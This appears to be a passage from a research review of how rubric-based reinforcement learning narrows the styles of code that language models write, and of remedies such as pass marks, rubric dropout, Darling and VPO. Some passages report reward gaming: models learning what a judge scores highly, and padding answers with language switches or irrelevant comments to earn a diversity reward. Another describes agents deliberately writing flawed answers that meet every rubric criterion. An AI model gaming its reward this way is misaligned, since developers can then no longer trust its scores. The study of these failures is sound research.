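| Li and colleagues | correctness rewards can leave one solution style | the direction of the penalty and the problems it covers |
| Motwani and colleagues | one rubric scheme preserves more entropy than another | the effect of a rubric and the effect of reinforcement learning |

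None of these studies varied the pretraining data. The Olmo base model was much more varied than its successors, so pretraining alone does not fully explain their uniformity. But the base model's correct answers were already fairly similar to each other. On GSM8K, it got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, and these had a Vendi score of only 1.7. The fully trained models got about 15 right, with scores between 1.3 and 1.6. In the experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, the policy usually settled on the answer it had preferred before training. Pretraining may therefore have a large influence on which style a model settles on, while later stages affect how consistently the model uses it.

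The evidence that training causes uniformity is strongest for supervised examples, at least for Olmo 3, but these examples can also hide the influence of a reward. When another model writes the examples, the rewards used to train that model affect them too. If its developer had rewarded short functions and plentiful docstrings, a new model could learn both habits by imitation, without receiving a quality reward itself. Filtering examples with a rubric, as Sun and colleagues did, would have a similar effect. In a comparison of training stages, these habits would appear to come from supervised fine-tuning, although they began with a quality reward.

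The order of the training stages also limits how much variety a late reward can remove. The Think model had only about 34% of the base model's variety left when reinforcement learning began, so a quality reward added at that point could remove no more than that on this measure. It could also add variety, as Cursor intended when it rewarded Composer for using more of its tools.

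## Can a reward penalise sloppy code without prescribing one style?

A quality reward has to separate sloppy programs from clean ones, but it need not rank the clean ones against each other. Developers can change how the score becomes a reward, which criteria count at each step, or whether unusual solutions earn extra reward. Researchers have tested three ideas on code: discarding suspect programs instead of penalising them, rewarding sets of answers with different strengths, and asking a model for another solution after training. They have tested the other ideas only on medical and science questions, chat requests or competition mathematics, or not at all.

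### A pass mark instead of a sum

In the invented election example, the three-part rubric gave the counting program 1.00, the cancelling program 0.75 and the sloppy program 0.50. A developer could use those scores directly as rewards, or could set a pass mark of 0.7. Under the second scheme, a correct program at or above the mark earns 1, a correct program below it earns 0.5, and a program that fails its tests earns nothing. The table shows the advantages in a GRPO group with one program of each kind, including the division by the standard deviation:

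| Program | Reward from the sum | Advantage | Reward with the pass mark | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1.00 | +1.22 | 1.0 | +0.71 |
| Cancelling | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.0 | +0.71 |
| Sloppy | 0.50 | −1.22 | 0.5 | −1.41 |

The difference grows once the model stops writing the sloppy program. In a group with one counting and one cancelling program, the sum gives advantages of +1 and −1, so training now makes the cancelling program less likely. With the pass mark, both get an advantage of zero, so the group has no effect on training.

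The pass mark removes any incentive to improve beyond it. A counting program with an unused import also scores 0.75, because it meets the other two criteria, so it would earn the full reward and the model would have no reason to delete the import. The rubric score alone doesn't distinguish this real fault from the cancelling program's harmless departure from convention. A developer could make the criterion on unused code compulsory, as Cognition does with its blockers, and drop the one on library functions. Even with a pass mark, the developer still has to decide which criteria matter.

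A pass mark also lets small grading errors cause large differences in reward for programs that score near it. If the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the cancelling program falls below 0.7 about 16% of the time and loses half its reward. Lowering the mark to 0.6 nearly eliminates those failures, but the sloppy program then passes about 2% of the time.

Equal rewards also don't stop a policy from drifting toward one solution. When GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded two answers equally, nearly all their runs still settled on one.

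The case for a pass mark rests mostly on this arithmetic. In the closest experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on chat requests (*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*). One of the methods they compared, DivPO, picks out the high-quality answers and trains the model to prefer the most distinctive of them. The model then gave an average of 4.34 distinct kinds of answer on a novelty test, against 5.28 before training and 2.08 after ordinary GRPO. It won 43.5% of length-corrected quality comparisons, against 31.9% before training and 48.7% after GRPO. DivPO therefore kept most of the variety but improved quality less than GRPO did. However, it uses a different training algorithm from GRPO and favours unusual answers, whereas a pass mark would only score them the same as other passing answers.

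### Penalising or discarding suspect programs

A developer can penalise a program that a monitor flags as suspect, or exclude it from training. In a 2025 comparison on coding tasks, penalties reduced coding performance more than exclusion did when the monitor was inaccurate.

The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why. Suppose six of eight rollouts pass their tests, and the monitor wrongly flags one of the six. If the penalty cuts that program's reward to zero, its advantage is −1.29, the same as for the two programs that failed, so training makes a correct program less likely. If the developer instead discards the flagged program, the update neither rewards nor punishes it directly.

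Discarding also has a drawback, because training never directly lowers the probability of a program that really is sloppy. Such programs become rarer only as others become more likely. Discarding doesn't fully protect an unusual style either. If the monitor flags most cancelling programs, the flagged ones never receive a positive advantage, while the five remaining correct programs in the example each receive +0.63. Cancelling would decline more slowly than under a penalty, but it could still disappear.

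### Changing which criteria count

A developer can also still add up the scores for each criterion but vary the criteria. With a fixed rubric, the same features earn marks at every training step, and general criteria such as "well-organised" apply to many tasks. A model that finds one layout that satisfies such a criterion can use it almost everywhere.

*Rubric Dropout* tests a simple remedy. At each training step, the system ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria in each rubric, always keeping at least three. It scores every rollout in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the Qwen3 models' answers to separate test questions.

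Late in training, the eight-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% on the science test with half the criteria dropped and 50.4% with none dropped. On the medical test, it averaged 30.1% and 28.2%. The best scores at any point differed less (69.8% and 67.5% in science, 31.5% and 31.2% in medicine). Dropping criteria therefore mainly slowed the decline after the peak, so a developer who stopped each run at its best point would gain much less from it.

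The science answers also seemed to stay more varied with dropout, as the policy's entropy averaged 0.347 with it and 0.295 without it. Late in training, the model without dropout wrote answers that consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. This is useful evidence that a fixed rubric can push prose towards a template, although the researchers ran each set-up only once.

Dropout would not remove a style preference already in a code rubric. Suppose two clean programs differ only on the standard-library criterion. They tie when the system drops that criterion, so the update does nothing, but whenever the system keeps it, GRPO pushes against the program that fails it as hard as before. Dropping half the criteria would therefore roughly halve the speed of the drift without changing its direction. According to the paper's analysis, before GRPO rescales the rewards, random dropping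 preserves the average preference and only adds noise.

A preference can also remain in the reward when criteria overlap. A code rubric might contain one item for a docstring and another for documented parameters. If the system drops each independently half the time, at least one remains three quarters of the time. *Rubric Dropout* therefore also tests *block dropout*, which removes criteria with similar wording together. This raised the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

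POW3R takes the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. In the medical runs, it averaged 27.0% late in training, below the 28.2% of ordinary rubric training. That may matter for code, because once nearly all rollouts pass the important checks, the criteria that still separate them could be minor ones about style.

Instead of dropping criteria at random, Lan (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, trains on one kind at a time. Lan sorts medical criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. The reward in each stage comes only from the criteria in one class. Lan compared this with the usual weighted sum on HealthBench, using 4,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing:

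| Model | Score with the sum | Score with alternating classes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Each training step also took roughly half as long. But Qwen3-32B was both the training judge and the test judge, so a model could have gained partly by learning what that judge scores highly. When Lan trained with a weaker judge, Qwen3-4B, alternating did not prevent inflated scores. Qwen3-4B gave the alternating model 0.84 and the larger judge gave it 0.66, compared with 0.85 and 0.63 for the model trained on the sum.

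Lan's explanation is that adding the classes together makes the rewards in a group more alike, which weakens the learning signal. In a test on a frozen model, the variance of the rewards was 0.10 for the sum and between 0.16 and 0.20 for single classes. But GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which should cancel a difference in scale alone. Reward variance also doesn't show how varied the answers are, and Lan did not measure whether the trained models' answers became more or less alike.

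Alternating between criteria could even strengthen a style preference in code temporarily, because no other criterion would offset a preference for one convention during a stage that rewards only communication or layout. A developer would at least need to keep the tests in every stage, so that a program that fails them could not earn reward for good presentation.

### Looking for mistakes in the rubric

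A more direct approach is to correct the criteria before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by repeatedly attacking and repairing the rubric. One LLM agent writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A separate judge confirms the defect, and another agent revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. A reviewer then checks that the revision has kept the other valid criteria. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

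In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, so the answer earned full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Across nine sets of pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, versus 70.1% for rubrics an LLM wrote directly. The gains were smaller on the two sets that contained code, from 69.2% to 72.6% on one and from 69.0% to 71.7% on the other. These code results only measure grading, and the researchers trained models on 2,000 general chat requests.

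The results of that training show how much length and formatting can contribute to an apparent gain in quality. The table gives win rates for Qwen2.5-7B on two chat benchmarks, before and after statistical corrections for length or style. ChasingTail is a competing method that refines rubrics by studying existing answers:

| Rubrics used for training | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard, uncorrected | Arena-Hard, style-corrected |
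|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.7% | 28.9% | 50.8% | 53.5% |
| Written directly by an LLM | 32.9% | 30.2% | 52.0% | 54.1% |
| ChasingTail | 40.0% | 31.9% | 56.7% | 55.0% |
| RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

RubricArmor comes out ahead after the corrections, and Yang and colleagues conclude that its models improved by completing the task properly rather than by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. The table only partly supports this, since correcting for length cuts RubricArmor's gain on AlpacaEval from 11.9 to 4.7 points. A corrected win rate also does not measure variety, because a model could win with equally short answers that all follow one plan.

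A rubric that prescribes one style gives low scores to good answers. RubricArmor looks for the opposite error, bad answers that score well, and repairing a rubric to fix those can lead it to reject more good answers. In one variant, the attacking agent described possible defects without writing an answer to demonstrate them, and accuracy on a set of difficult chat pairs fell from 74.7% to 69.1%. The researchers suggest that unverified repairs can penalise valid answers.

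For code, the same loop could run in the other direction. One agent would write correct, clean programs that score poorly on the rubric, and another would remove or loosen the criterion responsible. FrontierCode already does a small version of this by hand, with one alternative solution per task. An automated version could try many more, but it would need a reliable way to confirm that each alternative was clean. It would be particularly useful for rubrics that an LLM has written for one codebase, since those can permit only one fix.

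### Rewarding different answers

Removing a preference may not be enough if training drifts towards one answer anyway. Li and colleagues therefore developed Darling, which gives extra credit to answers that differ from the rest of their group. A trained classifier compares the answers in pairs and decides which ones mean the same thing. Each answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and then:

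reward = quality × diversity

Suppose a group contains six counting programs and two cancelling programs, all with a quality score of 1. Each counting program differs from two of the other seven, so its reward is 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29. Each cancelling program differs from six, so its reward is 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. Training would favour cancelling until the two methods were about equally common. Because the reward multiplies quality by difference instead of adding them, a program with zero quality earns nothing, however unusual it is.

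On chat requests, Darling raised both quality and variety. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with Darling on 10,000 prompts, gave 5.49 distinct kinds of answer and won 55.2% of the length-corrected comparisons. With ordinary GRPO and the same quality scores, it gave 2.08 kinds and won 48.7%. GRPO reduced variety far more here than in the tests GX-Chen and colleagues ran with a learned reward model, so the amount of narrowing evidently depends on the model and the set-up.

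Li and colleagues did not train on code. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B's average success rate in a single attempt was 26.9% with Darling and 23.4% with GRPO. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeded was 61.0% with Darling and 53.4% with GRPO. On one set of difficult chat prompts, Darling's win rate was slightly lower than GRPO's (31.1% against 33.9%), but the margins of error overlap.

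The result depends heavily on what counts as different. When the researchers measured diversity by unusual four-word sequences instead, the mathematics model learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was. Its single-attempt success rate fell to 22.5%, below that of ordinary GRPO. A similar reward for code would probably encourage odd variable names and irrelevant comments. Darling also needed training that didn't divide by the standard deviation. With that division, the chat model gave 3.35 kinds of answer instead of 5.49.

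Even with an accurate classifier, the reward could favour sloppy code. If seven counting programs each have a quality of 1 and one sloppy program with a different structure has a quality of 0.5, each counting program earns 0.14 and the sloppy one earns 0.50. The developer could help prevent this by setting a pass mark and giving every program below it a quality of zero before multiplying.

*Vector Policy Optimization* (VPO; Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) rewards variety without separately measuring how different the answers are. Each rollout contains three answers, which the model writes one after another so that it can see what it has already tried. The grader keeps parts of the reward, such as the results of individual tests, separate. The system then draws many random sets of weights for these parts, finds the best score among the three answers under each set, and uses the average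 of those best scores as the reward for the whole rollout.

Suppose the parts are readability and memory use. The counting program scores 1 for readability and 0.5 for memory use, and the cancelling program scores the reverse. Several copies of either program earn an average of 0.75. A rollout with both earns more, averaging 0.875, because the counting program scores higher when readability has more weight and the cancelling program scores higher when memory use does.

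Four of their five main tests did not involve programming contests. They were a maze with items to collect, reading questions that require several steps (MuSiQue), chains of clues (EUREQA), and calls to software tools (ToolRL). Each figure below is the average score of the best answer in a sample of 3 or 30:

| Task | GRPO, best of 3 | VPO, best of 3 | GRPO, best of 30 | VPO, best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
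| Maze | 0.432 | 0.512 | 0.432 | 0.593 |
| MuSiQue | 0.711 | 0.742 | 0.728 | 0.832 |
| EUREQA | 0.212 | 0.213 | 0.236 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.921 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 0.952 |

In the maze, the GRPO-trained model gained almost nothing from extra samples, which suggests that it wrote nearly the same route every time. The VPO-trained model did better but lost some of what the original model could do. The original model's best of 30 samples scored 0.714, higher than either trained model's.

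The fifth test used contest programming. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with each method and tested it on 279 held-out problems from LiveCodeBench. The GRPO model did better with a single attempt, but the VPO model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. They then had a search program repeatedly revise each model's solutions to 32 of the hardest problems, which neither model had solved in 30 attempts. Over 200 rounds, the VPO model kept solving new problems, while the GRPO model stopped improving early.

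This is the best evidence from code that training can preserve useful alternatives, but the reward measured correctness, not style. A user who asks for only one program is also less likely to get one that works. VPO preserves only differences that change the scores. If counting and cancelling score the same on every criterion, a rollout with both earns no more than one with two copies of either. In a test with five general quality scores that nearly always agreed with one another, VPO did no better than ordinary methods in absolute terms. A developer who wanted VPO to keep the cancelling program would need a criterion on which that program does better, such as memory use.

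### Showing the model the criteria

Training cannot reinforce a solution that the policy never writes, so a rare method may disappear before it earns any reward. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, use the rubric to prompt answers that the model would not otherwise produce. In a group of eight rollouts, the first prompt includes the whole rubric, the ones after it include progressively fewer criteria, and the last includes none. They remove these hints about a fifth of the way through training. Each update trains the model to write the successful answers without seeing the rubric.

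On a medical test of 500 questions, this method, called RuscaRL, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 23.4 to 56.4. Training with the same rubrics only as rewards gave 52.0. When the model saw every criterion throughout training, it scored only 36.8, probably because it came to depend on the hints. RuscaRL's advantage over using rubrics only as rewards was smaller when the model had first learned from example answers (56.9 against 55.5). On a creative-writing test, without that first step, RuscaRL scored slightly lower than rewards alone (38.6 against 38.8).

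Under RuscaRL, the policy's entropy rose at first and then fell, while in ordinary rubric training it fell throughout. The early rise shows wider exploration, but because entropy later fell, the finished model may not be more varied. Zhou and colleagues' main tests covered medicine, writing and instruction following. In code, the effect would depend on how the hints were worded. A criterion such as "uses little memory" might lead the model to try cancelling for the first time, whereas one that specified the class and method to edit would steer every hinted rollout towards the same patch.

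### Asking for another solution

These changes to training may be unnecessary if the model can still write the alternatives on request. Jangra and Muresan tried two ways of asking for more varied contest programs. In *verbalized sampling*, the model lists several solutions in one reply and estimates how likely each one is. In *iterative prompting*, the model sees its earlier solutions and must write a different one. The best result was 70.5% of human diversity, compared with 31% for the highest-scoring model under ordinary sampling.

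The models could therefore use at least some of the missing methods, but seldom did so by default. Asking for alternatives takes extra computing time, and Li and colleagues note that earlier evaluations of such prompts often found more variety but lower quality. A coding agent could make the request itself, test the alternatives and compare their speed or memory use. But a programmer who accepts the first program that works would still usually get the counting version.
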